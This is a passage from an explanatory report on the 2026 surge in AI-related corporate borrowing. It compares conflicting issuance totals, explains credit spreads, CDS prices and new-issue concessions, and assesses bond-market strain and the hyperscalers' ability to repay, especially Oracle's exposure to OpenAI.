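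According to Goldman's figures, the AI industry had borrowed 52% more by July than in all of 2025, and the hyperscalers had borrowed 80% more. The Global Treasurer puts AI bond sales in 2025 at about $120 billion, which would make $489 billion a fourfold increase, but $120 billion is close to other counts for the hyperscalers alone.

The companies' accounts are also hard to reconcile with $489 billion of new debt. By Leung's count, the five had a total of $430 billion in borrowings in the spring of 2026, including bonds they sold years earlier.

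In October, nearly the same number appeared for a different period. The summary above The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) says the tech giants had borrowed around $500 billion "since 2024". The article's description for search engines says "in 2024" instead, but the hyperscalers sold only about $20 billion of bonds that year. Even the period since 2024 looks too short for $500 billion of borrowing. Adding $20 billion for 2024, $109 billion for 2025 and the highest available estimate for 2026, $296 billion, gives $425 billion. The remaining $75 billion or so might be loans or private deals.

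### Four totals in one summer

Issuance is the amount of new debt that borrowers sell in a period, before subtracting repayments. Four totals from the summer of 2026 differ mainly because analysts chose different borrowers, types of debt, and cutoff dates.

The narrowest counts cover only the biggest companies' own bonds. Duprey's *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) counts $159 billion for five companies in the first five months. Goldman Sachs' *Will AI-driven corporate debt strain credit markets* (2026) counts more than $170 billion for the four biggest tech companies, and by early August the bank's figure was $194 billion. According to cnyes' *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* (2026), the $194 billion covers four companies and excludes Microsoft. Lynam attributed it to the hyperscalers as a group. Both descriptions are right if Microsoft sold no bonds in those months.

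S&P Global counted $225 billion, as Ma reported, because it added "related entities" such as Nvidia. Its sister business S&P Global Market Intelligence counted $302 billion for just the five hyperscalers by 22 July, but that includes new shares, which are not debt because a company doesn't have to repay its shareholders. If the bonds in that total were the same as those Goldman counted, the companies raised about $108 billion from shares. Market Intelligence's total had reached $255 billion by about 10 June, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

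| Count | Whose money | What it includes | Up to | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, hyperscalers | Hyperscalers | Debt sold worldwide | Early August | $194bn |
| S&P Global, reported by Ma | Hyperscalers and related firms such as Nvidia | Bonds | Midyear | $225bn |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, reported by Axios | Five hyperscalers | Bonds and new shares | 22 July | $302bn |
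| Goldman Sachs, all AI | Anyone borrowing for AI | Bonds and loans worldwide | July | $489bn |

All four totals can be correct. The $302 billion total covers fewer companies than the $225 billion total but is larger because it includes share sales, which exceed the bonds of Nvidia and the other related firms. The $489 billion total excludes shares but adds loans and hundreds of billions of dollars borrowed by other companies.

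Borrowing totals also depend on whether they include bonds sold in foreign currencies. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn* (2026) reports that hyperscalers sold no bonds outside the dollar market in 2024, but that foreign currencies are now a core part of their funding. Alphabet alone borrowed in yen, Canadian dollars, Swiss francs and sterling within a year. 中财网 credits Alphabet with only about $20 billion of bonds in 2026, but the company's long-term debt rose by about $52 billion in the first half of the year. Debt cannot normally rise by more than the company has newly borrowed, so the $20 billion figure must be incomplete. It may cover only dollar bonds.

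New borrowing can exceed the increase in what a company owes, because some of the money may repay old debt. Suppose Marlow Bread sells a new $70,000 bond and uses $60,000 of the proceeds to pay off its old one. Its issuance is $70,000, but its debt rises by only $10,000. An analyst would use the $70,000 to measure how much money investors must provide and the $10,000 to measure how much more the bakery owes.

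### A rise of 973.7%

S&P Global's $225 billion figure was 973.7% higher than a year earlier, which was the source of Fortune's headline about a "nearly 1,000% surge". This implies that the same group sold about $21 billion of bonds in the first half of 2025. That is plausible, because most of the hyperscalers' bond sales that year came in the last four months. According to IESE Insight, Oracle sold $18 billion in September 2025, Meta $30 billion on 30 October and Alphabet $25 billion in November.

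The rise over the full year will be much smaller. S&P Global expected borrowing of $400 billion in 2026, between three and four times the hyperscalers' 2025 total. That ratio is a little too high because the $400 billion includes related firms. The forecast also implies slower borrowing in the second half, since doubling the first half's $225 billion would give $450 billion.

### The counts by late autumn

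Bloomberg published a larger bond count on 29 October, finding that cloud companies and data centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of debt since January (董, 2026, *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*). This was about a third of the year's increase in worldwide bond sales. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

Bloomberg's total was more than six times the amount at the same point in 2025, but this multiple also depends on the cutoff date. It implies that the 2025 figure was at most about $61 billion, and that period apparently ended just before Meta's $30 billion sale. Including the sale in the 2025 figure would have lowered the multiple to about four.

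EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the same $368 billion but describes it as investment-grade debt only. In 董's account, the $368 billion is part of Bloomberg's worldwide total, which includes both investment-grade and junk bonds, so the $368 billion may also include junk-rated developers' debt.

EconoTimes does not say who produced the $599 billion estimate in its headline or exactly which deals it includes, so the estimate deserves less weight than the Federal Reserve's measure. The Fed's figure had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It includes structured credit (bonds backed by pools of loans or other assets) and project finance as well as ordinary corporate bonds, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

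The Fed's measure leaves out some private lending. EconoTimes explains that it includes Rule 144A securities, which large institutions can buy and trade without SEC registration, but excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, in which a borrower deals directly with a small group of investors. Whether the Fed's total includes a privately financed data centre's debt can therefore depend on which legal route the borrower chose.

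The Fed's figure fits Goldman's well, although the two institutions did not count exactly the same deals. If borrowing had continued at the monthly pace in Goldman's count, it would have reached about $660 billion by the start of October and $735 billion by the end of the month.

Their percentages are harder to compare. Goldman's Zach Ablon said in the podcast that AI made up about 18% of the year's investment-grade issuance. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed's figure was about 31%. The Fed's comparison excludes financial companies, including the banks that are the three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market. Ablon seems to have counted only the hyperscalers, since his 2025 figure of $108 billion matches the one Lynam gave for them.

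Both the Fed and Bloomberg stopped counting just before a week of heavy fundraising. The Fed's report used data up to 28 October. From 29 October to 5 November, four companies building AI data centres raised $50 billion and another €15 billion, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). If all of that was debt of the kind the Fed counts, that week added roughly a tenth to the Fed's total for the year.

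A late cut-off may also explain EconoTimes's wide range for the five hyperscalers' own bonds in 2026, $228 billion to $296 billion. The $68 billion gap is about the amount raised in that one week. Goldman had expected about $250 billion for the full year, assuming the companies would borrow a third of their capex. For 2027 it expected them to borrow 35%, or about $400 billion according to cnyes, plus $300 billion in project finance and data centre deals.

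### Did borrowing beat the forecast?

In June Duprey reported that Morgan Stanley expected global AI-related debt issuance to exceed $570 billion in 2026, more than double the previous record. The Fed's measure was already 19% above the $570 billion figure with at least two months of the year left. The $599 billion estimate was 5% above the same figure.

Morgan Stanley probably used a narrower definition than Goldman. If $570 billion was more than double the record, Morgan Stanley's count for 2025 must have been below $285 billion, while Goldman's was $322 billion. Some of the overshoot may therefore come from comparing Morgan Stanley's forecast with another institution's wider measure. But Morgan Stanley said the total would "top" $570 billion, so a higher figure does not contradict its forecast, which was more likely too cautious than wrong.

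EconoTimes also says "broader measures" of the year's issuance ranged from $570 billion to $680 billion. The lower figure matches Morgan Stanley's forecast and the higher one is the Fed's count, so the range may mix a prediction made in June with debt that borrowers had sold by October.

### Why issuance should not be added to the $1.65 trillion

Issuance is a flow, measured over a period of time, while Nikkei's $1.65 trillion is a stock, measured on a particular date. The year's issuance total keeps growing as borrowers take on new debt, even if they repay old debt just as fast, whereas a stock can rise or fall.

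The Fed's $680 billion figure for AI borrowing is a flow, and its estimate of more than $1.1 trillion in outstanding public debt is a stock. Adding them would count most of this year's bonds twice, because a bond sold in March and not yet repaid is already part of the $1.1 trillion. The figures suggest that well over half of the outstanding debt was less than a year old, although they may not cover quite the same deals.

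News outlets can easily confuse total debt with the amount added over a period. The Next Web's headline says Big Tech's AI debt "just hit $350bn". The Global Treasurer gives about the same figure for the debt the five companies had added over five years. Both can be true only if the companies had no such debt at the start of those five years.

Adding Goldman's $489 billion to Nikkei's $1.65 trillion, for a total of about $2.1 trillion, would count much of the same money twice, first as a commitment and then as the borrowing that pays for it. Suppose Marlow Bread sells a $40,000 bond to pay for its oven on delivery. Its remaining commitments fall from $280,000 to $240,000 and its borrowings rise by $40,000, so it still has $280,000 to pay, apart from interest. Adding the bond to the original commitments would count the oven twice and give $320,000.

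An industry-wide count like Goldman's also includes loans to landlords, who repay them from rent that is already in Nikkei's total. The larger the share of the $489 billion that went to developers with hyperscaler tenants, the more the two totals overlap.

Two amounts outstanding on the same date can reasonably be added if the total is labeled correctly. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England did this when it put the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including debt and contractual commitments, at just over $4 trillion. For the five companies in the spring of 2026, Leung's $430 billion of borrowings plus $1.65 trillion of commitments comes to about $2.08 trillion. That total is close to the mistaken sum, but it measures what the five companies had borrowed or promised to pay, whereas most of the $489 billion in the mistaken sum was other companies' debt.

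## Can bond buyers keep absorbing it? Fortune's warning tested

In the Fortune article of 31 July, Ma argued that investors' willingness to fund this borrowing has limits and that the "AI debt orgy can't last forever".

The companies had just confirmed their spending plans, and Amazon had raised its own, so Ma expected many more bonds. Lenders were already charging the companies more to borrow, and S&P Global described market participants as "growing leery". The US Treasury also needed lenders, because the government was heading for a budget deficit of nearly $2 trillion. The Federal Reserve bought trillions of dollars of government bonds during the pandemic, but it is no longer a big buyer, which leaves more for private investors to buy. According to the research firm Capital Economics, if companies and governments kept borrowing at the pace of the first half, together they would sell more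 debt relative to GDP than in any year on record outside the pandemic.

Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting and consulting firm RSM, expected federal deficits to raise borrowing costs for companies and the government. He wrote that "at some point" capital would "flow less freely", but he thought demand for corporate and government debt was still strong. Neither he nor Ma gave a date, which makes the warning hard to prove wrong, since no amount of successful borrowing rules out trouble later.

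The warning could also mean either that the companies will sell all the bonds they want but pay more interest, or that they won't find enough buyers at any interest rate they would accept and will have to build less. Brusuelas mostly predicted higher interest rates, while the headline suggests that the borrowing will stop.

### How strain shows in a bond market

A large company sells bonds through banks, which propose a yield (the yearly return a buyer earns at the price paid) and collect orders, often within a day. If the orders far exceed the amount on sale, the banks can lower the yield. The total of these orders, called the order book, is a quick but rough measure of demand, because investors often ask for more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it, and some withdraw when the yield falls.

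A credit spread is the gap between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a ten-year Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 80 basis points.

A new bond usually has to yield slightly more than the same company's older bonds to attract investors. Bankers call this extra yield a new-issue concession. If the older bonds yield 5.3% and the new one 5.5%, the concession is 20 basis points. If a company sells bonds every few months, the concessions can add up, because its older bonds may fall in price until they yield as much as the new one, and the next bond would then usually have to yield even more.

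A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price is a yearly fee. At 212 basis points, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $212,000 a year. Traders commonly assume that bondholders would recover 40% of their money after a default and lose 60%. On that assumption, the fee implies a yearly chance of default of about

2.12% / 0.6 ≈ 3.5%,

or roughly 16% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of CDS want a reward for taking the risk as well as enough to cover their expected losses.

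Small changes in a spread matter much less to the borrower than to the lender. Suppose a company sells a $25 billion bond and has to pay an extra 0.4 percentage points:

$25 billion × 0.004 = $100 million a year.

Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion of cash in the year to March 2026, so $100 million would be less than 0.1% of that. But if an investor has just bought a 30-year bond paying 5% and the company's next bond has to yield 5.4%, the older bond will be worth only about 94 cents on the dollar. That is a loss on paper of more than a year's interest, which is a good reason to hesitate before lending to a company that will soon borrow more.

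### The evidence in July

An earlier bond sale by Amazon is a good example of Ma's point. On 7 July the company sold $25 billion of bonds in what Bank of America called a "surprise" deal, according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*. Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale* reports that orders peaked at $62 billion. That was about 2.5 times the amount on sale. In March, Amazon had sold $37 billion of dollar bonds and drawn about $126 billion of orders, one of the largest order books ever for a company, according to Treasury & Risk's *Amazon Issuing Nearly $50 Billion in Bonds* (2026). By those figures, orders were 3.4 times the amount sold, but Bank of America put the ratio at 3.2, perhaps because some investors dropped out before the final count.

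Amazon also had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. In a March article, Gerut had cited premiums of 10 to 15 basis points for Alphabet and Meta. Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widened 6 to 15 basis points on the day of Amazon's sale. "Investors are pushing back," Bank of America wrote, though it did not yet consider the resistance very significant. The Next Web reported that some investors were selling older Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle bonds to make room for new ones.

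The sharpest warning sign was at Oracle, the hyperscaler with the weakest credit rating. Axios reported that the price of its five-year CDS reached a record 212 basis points in late July. It had been 80 the previous November, then the highest in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). By the same arithmetic as above, the implied chance of default within five years rose from about 6% to 16%.

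Axios linked the record to cheap, open-source Chinese AI models, which might reduce the profit from renting out computing power. If that is right, investors were worried about Oracle's business as well as the number of bonds for sale. CDS prices had also crept up for stronger technology companies, though Axios described credit worries about the biggest ones as relatively small. Apple, which has not spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, had the lowest CDS price among them.

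### A market in two parts

By September, buyers were demanding higher yields from AI companies than from other borrowers with good credit ratings. Spreads on AI-related bonds were about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for the investment-grade market as a whole, according to Goldman Sachs data in KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report. The 37-basis-point gap is close to the 0.4 percentage points in the example above.

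The bank BNY found that Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete a bond sale in August. In September, the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition and received $65 billion of orders, or 4.8 times the amount on sale. Demand was so strong that the spread on its 30-year bond narrowed by 35 basis points during the sale. Aon's order book suggests that investors still had plenty of money but preferred to lend it to borrowers other than the hyperscalers. Ma, by contrast, had described the Treasury and the technology companies as competing for limited money.

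Part of the problem was that borrowing was unpredictable. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters that a surprise sale a few months after the last one can undermine confidence and make later deals more expensive. The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026) reported that Amazon had told its bankers in July that it did not plan to borrow again in 2026. Two months later, it raised £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion) from its first sterling bonds, according to Sunil's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (2026).

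Amazon may have been talking only about dollar bonds. Its March and July bond sales total $62 billion, and Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts its dollar borrowing for the year at $63 billion, so it seems to have sold almost no dollar bonds after July. Investors who already held Amazon's debt would still have had good reason to be annoyed, since the company owed more than its July message implied.

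Investors disagreed about why spreads had widened. Russell Brownback of the asset manager BlackRock attributed it to supply and demand. He said some double-A companies were paying almost as much to borrow as triple-B companies, which are rated several grades lower. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought lenders had become less confident in the hyperscalers themselves. According to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, he based this on CDS prices for banks, which had stayed steady even though banks sell more bonds than any other industry.

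The difference matters because a glut of bonds would ease if the companies borrowed less, whereas doubts about their finances might not. Slok's comparison is useful but does not rule out a glut, because banks have sold large amounts of debt for decades and investors have room for it in their portfolios. The hyperscalers' share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Such a fast rise could push up the price of insurance even if lenders thought the companies were as safe as before.

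### October: CoreWeave and the weaker borrowers

The worst trouble came in October at CoreWeave, a junk-rated company whose customers include Meta. Its chief executive tried to reassure investors by pointing to its backlog of contracted revenue not yet earned, but its shares and bonds kept falling. *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, described the episode as one of the deepest crises of confidence in the AI build-out so far.

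The yield on CoreWeave's bonds reached 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Hit 15% as AI Debt Risks Rise* (2026). At that rate, a new $1 billion bond would cost $150 million a year in interest, three times as much as at 5%, though the interest on fixed-rate bonds a company has already sold would not change. A company that relies on borrowing to grow could therefore find its next data centre unprofitable, even if investors were still willing to lend.

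The sell-off affected other borrowers. 董, citing Bloomberg, reports that the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt also jumped. Investment-grade bonds for individual US data centre projects were yielding as much as 7.2%. Repayment of these bonds depends on the success of one project, whereas Amazon or Alphabet can repay its debt from its whole business.

Yet companies, banks and governments worldwide raised a record $6.61 trillion from bonds between January and the end of October, 15% more than in the same period a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Five of the ten largest corporate issuers in the US were technology companies.

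Bloomberg ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest issuer, ahead of France and Britain, but the ranking must leave out a great deal of government debt, probably the bonds that governments sell at regular auctions. The US government is missing from the top of the list even though it was running a deficit of nearly $2 trillion. The ranking is better evidence of Amazon's size among borrowers that sell bonds through banks than of Amazon needing more money than France.

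### November: the buyers return

The week of fundraising that began on 29 October brought in about $67 billion and directly tested demand, since it came so soon after CoreWeave's slump. That week Meta opened its first euro bond sale, which Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026) called a test for the technology sector. 董 reports that Morgan Stanley bankers had expected a busy November after two volatile months, partly because some companies could not put off paying for their projects.

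Borrowing was still expensive in late November, when EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) put the concession on new AI-linked bonds at 18 to 20 basis points. That was normal by then but had been unusual in July, when Amazon paid almost the same and Bank of America called Amazon's deal the weakest by a hyperscaler since the previous October. The EconoTimes article also puts the year's AI-related issuance at $705 billion, about 40% of it from hyperscalers. It does not name the source of its data, but these figures look like an update of Goldman's July count.

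If both totals come from Goldman, AI companies borrowed about 30% less per day between late July and late November than earlier in the year. Some borrowers may have held back because of the higher cost. But S&P Global had forecast a slower second half for the hyperscalers before the autumn's trouble began, so the slowdown is weak evidence that lenders were turning borrowers away.

| Gauge | Earlier reading | Later reading |
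|---|---|---|
| Orders for Amazon's dollar bonds, relative to the amount sold | 3.2 times (March 2026) | 2.5 times (July 2026) |
| Concession on new AI bonds | 10–15 basis points (Alphabet and Meta, reported in March 2026) | 18–20 basis points (late November 2026) |
| Price of Oracle's five-year CDS | 80 basis points (November 2025) | 212 basis points (late July 2026) |
| Spread on all investment-grade bonds | 78 basis points (September 2026) | High 70s (late November 2026) |

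The last row is the best evidence against a general shortage of lenders. EconoTimes reports that investment-grade spreads rose only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%. Even after that rise, spreads were lower than they had been about three-quarters of the time since the 2008 financial crisis.

At the bottom of the junk market, spreads on CCC-rated bonds passed 1,200 basis points, or 12 percentage points. Some distressed AI-linked borrowers had estimated default probabilities above 60%. Most CCC companies have nothing to do with data centres, so AI borrowing cannot explain all of that stress. But weak AI companies were trying to borrow when investors were avoiding weak companies of every kind.

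### Competition with the Treasury

A company's borrowing cost is the government's yield plus the company's spread, so it can rise even when lenders trust the company as much as ever. Axios made this point in July, when Treasury yields were already climbing. By late October some had reached their highest level since 2002, according to 董.

AI borrowing may have contributed to that rise. Bank of America thought Amazon's July sale had helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by eight basis points. In a broader study, the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East Asian economies, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements had raised the yield by nearly four basis points, Newsroom America reports. AMRO attributed the effect partly to the additional long-term bonds that investors had to hold and partly to AI investment itself.

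Four basis points is 0.04 percentage points, a small part of the cost of a bond yielding around 5%. 董 mentions other pressures on markets in October, including high oil prices, tension in the Middle East and a sell-off in French government bonds. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, saw a slower and perhaps larger effect. She said AI's demand for capital was putting upward pressure on the neutral interest rate, the level that neither stimulates an economy nor slows it. If she is right, AI companies are helping to raise borrowing costs for everyone. Brusuelas also warned of higher borrowing costs, but he blamed federal deficits.

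Higher Treasury yields also attract lenders. Brill, who runs investment-grade lending in North America for the asset manager Invesco, wrote on 30 November that yields were near the top fifth of their range over the past decade. Many investors care more about that total return than about the spread, so competition from the Treasury makes company bonds more attractive to them, as long as they don't expect yields to rise much further.

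### Why buyers may cope, and what could stop them

Life insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of the hyperscalers' longest bonds. They have to pay policyholders and pensioners decades from now, and a 30- or 40-year bond gives them income over a similar period. Alphabet even sold a 100-year bond in February. Anders Persson of the asset manager Nuveen told Gerut in March that such sales showed investors were very comfortable with the risk.

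Kevin SigRist, who manages North Carolina's $143 billion pension fund, was less keen. He liked yields near 5% but held fewer hyperscaler bonds than the market average because the spreads were "very, very tight". A wider spread gives a buyer like him a reason to lend more. Higher borrowing costs can therefore keep the market open, which is the main weakness in the idea that growing reluctance must end in a halt.

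The companies have also found new lenders abroad. By Brill's count, Amazon and Alphabet borrowed the equivalent of about $71 billion in foreign currencies in 2026, or 31% of the hyperscaler bond total. Brill lists no foreign bonds for Meta, so the figures probably leave out its euro sale. Amazon's first euro bond sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion, a corporate record in that currency, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026) explains that a company borrowing this much would raise its own costs if it relied on a single market.

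Some of these markets are small, however. On 12 November, Alphabet's first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew early orders worth about US$5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). These orders, which included some from the banks arranging the sale, were worth only a fifth of what Amazon had raised in dollars on one day in July. The money was not especially cheap either, as Alphabet's ten-year Hong Kong dollar bond yielded 5.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

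So far, borrowing seems to have become more expensive for the hyperscalers but has not stopped. Alphabet completed its August sale by offering more yield, Amazon found buyers for bonds in sterling, and a week of large deals went ahead after CoreWeave's slump. The extra cost is also too small to change the hyperscalers' plans. John Queen of the investment firm Capital Group doubted that a company expecting AI to return 30% or more a year would care about another 50 or 100 basis points. Higher yields are therefore unlikely to restrain their building. In October, losing the ability to borrow was a much more realistic danger for CoreWeave.

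A halt is still possible for the stronger companies because some limits do not depend on price. Many funds cap how much they can lend to one borrower. A fund that reaches a 3% limit on Meta cannot buy more of its bonds, however high the yield. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were approaching their limits after counting the debt of related data centre vehicles along with the parent company's bonds. Meta can keep Hyperion's debt off its balance sheet, but these investors still count it towards their limit on Meta, so they can buy fewer of Meta's own bonds.

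Other investors have room to buy more but are waiting for lower prices. Brill was holding back cash to buy "as the market continues to cheapen", and Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said many investors were doing the same. Their money could help steady prices after a moderate fall. But some of the market's most willing lenders expect better terms later, so they have a reason to buy less now.

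Whether bond buyers can keep absorbing the debt depends largely on how long the borrowing keeps growing. In September, Goldman expected the hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026. Brill thought their borrowing needs could start to decline in 2028 as growth in capex slowed. Invesco may own the bonds Brill was writing about, so it would benefit if other investors believed this. If both forecasts are right, lenders will be under the most strain in 2027, when more of them may have reached their limits.

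## Is it too much? Whether the companies can pay, and who loses if they cannot

Business Today asked in an August headline whether big tech was borrowing too much. The answer depends on what "too much" means. A company may borrow more than it can repay, or it may repay every dollar but earn less on the investment than the money cost. An industry may also borrow more than the financial system can safely hold, so that losses at one company spread to others.

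Suppose Marlow Bread's second shop never makes a profit. If the first shop earns enough to pay the $24,000 rent, only the bakery's owners are worse off. If it doesn't, the landlord loses rent. And if the landlord borrowed to put up the building, the landlord's bank may lose money too, even though it never dealt with the bakery.

### Debt against cash flow

One rough test of whether a company can repay its debt is how long it would take if it stopped building and used all its operating cash flow for repayment. The table below uses the companies' own accounts, except for Amazon's debt, which is an estimate. That estimate adds the $99 billion of bonds that Brill counts for 2026 to the roughly $66 billion Amazon owed at the end of 2025, and ignores repayments. The last column repeats Eufinger and Sakasai's projections from May.

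| Company | Borrowings | Yearly operating cash flow | Months to repay | Projected 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $43bn (June 2025) | $136bn | 4 | Well below cash flow |
| Alphabet | $98bn (June 2026) | $165bn | 7 | Slightly below |
| Meta | $84bn (June 2026) | $116bn | 9 | Slightly below |
| Amazon | About $165bn (November 2026) | $149bn | 13 | Above |
| Oracle | $93bn (May 2025) | $21bn | 53 | About twice cash flow |

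Four of the five could repay everything in little more than a year. Oracle would need more than four years, and its figures predate most of its borrowing for AI. Oracle's debt-to-capital ratio, the share of long-term funding that comes from lenders rather than owners, is also much higher. City AM put it at 83.9%, compared with 27.9% for Meta and 10.3% for Alphabet. Those ratios predate some of 2026's biggest bond sales.

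However, the companies could not stop building immediately. At the end of June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion of short-term purchase commitments, more than its operations brought in during all of 2025. It might be able to cancel some of those orders, but it would still have to pay for many of them. Nikkei's "hidden debt" matters most for repayment because these commitments limit how quickly a company can cut its spending when revenue disappoints.

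In July Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, according to Axios. Its operations still produced a great deal of cash, but not enough to pay for its building programme that quarter. This does not mean Alphabet lost money, and it still had large savings.

Forecasts for the whole group also worsened during the year. Before Oracle's downgrade, the analyst Matt Britzman told City AM that the four largest companies would spend over $600 billion on capex in 2026, with nearly $700 billion of operating cash flow to pay for it. By September, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, put capex for the five hyperscalers at more than $800 billion, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

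Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found slightly less strain in data that ended in early 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), the data centre builders they studied were investing nearly as much as their operating cash flow. Chip makers were paying for their expansion themselves. One would expect this while the builders pay chip makers before earning anything from the chips.

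### $365 billion of debt, $323 billion of earnings

The most quoted defence of the borrowing in late November compared debt with earnings. Brill wrote that since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debt had risen by $365 billion and their EBITDA by $323 billion. EBITDA is yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, so it does not subtract the cost of equipment wearing out. The new debt is about 1.1 times the new yearly earnings, which would be a light burden for most companies.

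Both figures come from Brill's Fortune article and are presumably Invesco's, since he credits nobody else. Other counts make the debt figure believable. The bond sales Brill reports for 2026 add up to $229 billion, and Eufinger and Sakasai counted $109 billion for 2025, bringing the total to $338 billion. Loans could account for the rest.

The comparison is weak because EBITDA ignores the value that computers lose each year, so it overstates the earnings of companies that buy a lot of them. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers that last five years and add $25 billion a year to its EBITDA. That looks like a 25% return, but the servers also lose $20 billion of their value each year. After subtracting that loss, the company earns $5 billion a year, or 5%, which is about the rate Alphabet pays its bondholders.

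The $323 billion also includes growth in advertising, online shopping and office software, so it is a poor measure of whether the AI spending has paid off. This doesn't weaken Brill's argument about credit, because it doesn't matter to lenders which business the money comes from.

Brill expects the group's free cash flow to reach its lowest point in 2027, at about minus $200 billion, and to turn positive again by 2029. Part of that recovery comes from slower growth in capex. The rest relies on higher earnings, and he cites a projection that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029:

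1.30³ ≈ 2.2.

Earnings would more than double in three years. If they grew 15% a year instead, they would rise by only about half, and the companies would have to borrow for longer or build less.

The rating agencies were calm about repayment. In July, Moody's saw no imminent risk to the companies' investment-grade ratings, Axios reported. Its analysts called credit metrics "still very strong for most of these companies" but also saw "a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets".

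Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics (a separate business from the rating agency), had been more worried in December 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'*, quotes him as writing that borrowing "won't be their downfall" but that the debts could "quickly become a problem" if the companies disappointed investors and their shares fell. Share prices matter to lenders partly because a company with valuable shares can sell more of them to pay its debts.

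Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon can repay their debt if their earnings stay near current levels. The worry is that those earnings could fall once the equipment starts to wear out, and that the companies have signed commitments for future years when nobody knows what demand will be.

### Oracle and its largest customer

Oracle, by contrast, is one cut away from a junk rating after S&P downgraded it to BBB-. If that happened, funds restricted to investment-grade bonds would stop buying Oracle's bonds, and some would have to sell. S&P also cut Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, according to TechSpot. That makes it harder for Oracle to sell commercial paper, the very short-term debt that companies use to pay everyday bills.

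Much of the capacity in Oracle's new data centres, in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin, is for one customer, OpenAI. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, beginning in 2027. That would average about $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026.

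OpenAI cannot pay such sums from profit. Credit agencies do not expect it to be profitable until later in the decade, City AM reports, so it depends on fast-growing sales and on investors. If it could pay only half of what it had promised, Oracle would be short by $30 billion a year, more than the cash its operations generated in the year to May 2025. Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords, because its leases do not depend on OpenAI's payments.

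Shay Boloor, a strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, told Paoli that an OpenAI failure would probably not hurt the larger technology companies much but could hurt Oracle. The distinction is sound because Microsoft, which also sells a great deal of computing power to OpenAI, has far more cash flow from other customers than Oracle does to absorb a loss.

Oracle can pay its debts if OpenAI can pay Oracle, but nobody yet knows whether OpenAI can. If it cannot, Oracle could rent the unused capacity to other customers, though at a lower price if many data centres came onto the market together. Oracle also announced in February 2026 that about half of the $45 billion to $50 billion it planned to raise that year would come from shares and similar securities, which protects lenders at the shareholders' expense. Even so, the record price of insurance on its debt in July, which implied about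 a 16% chance of default within five years, seems fair.

### What a data centre has to earn

Brill thinks the main risk for lenders is that building gets ahead of demand, "regardless of whether these hyperscalers can meet their obligations".

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of that, or $27.3 billion. The other $13.7 billion pays for land, buildings and power infrastructure. Suppose the buildings last 20 years and the money costs 5% a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the campus must earn each year, in billions of dollars and before paying for electricity and staff,

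27.3/5 + 13.7/20 + 0.05 × 41 ≈ 8.2.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly earnings needed to break even |
|---|---|
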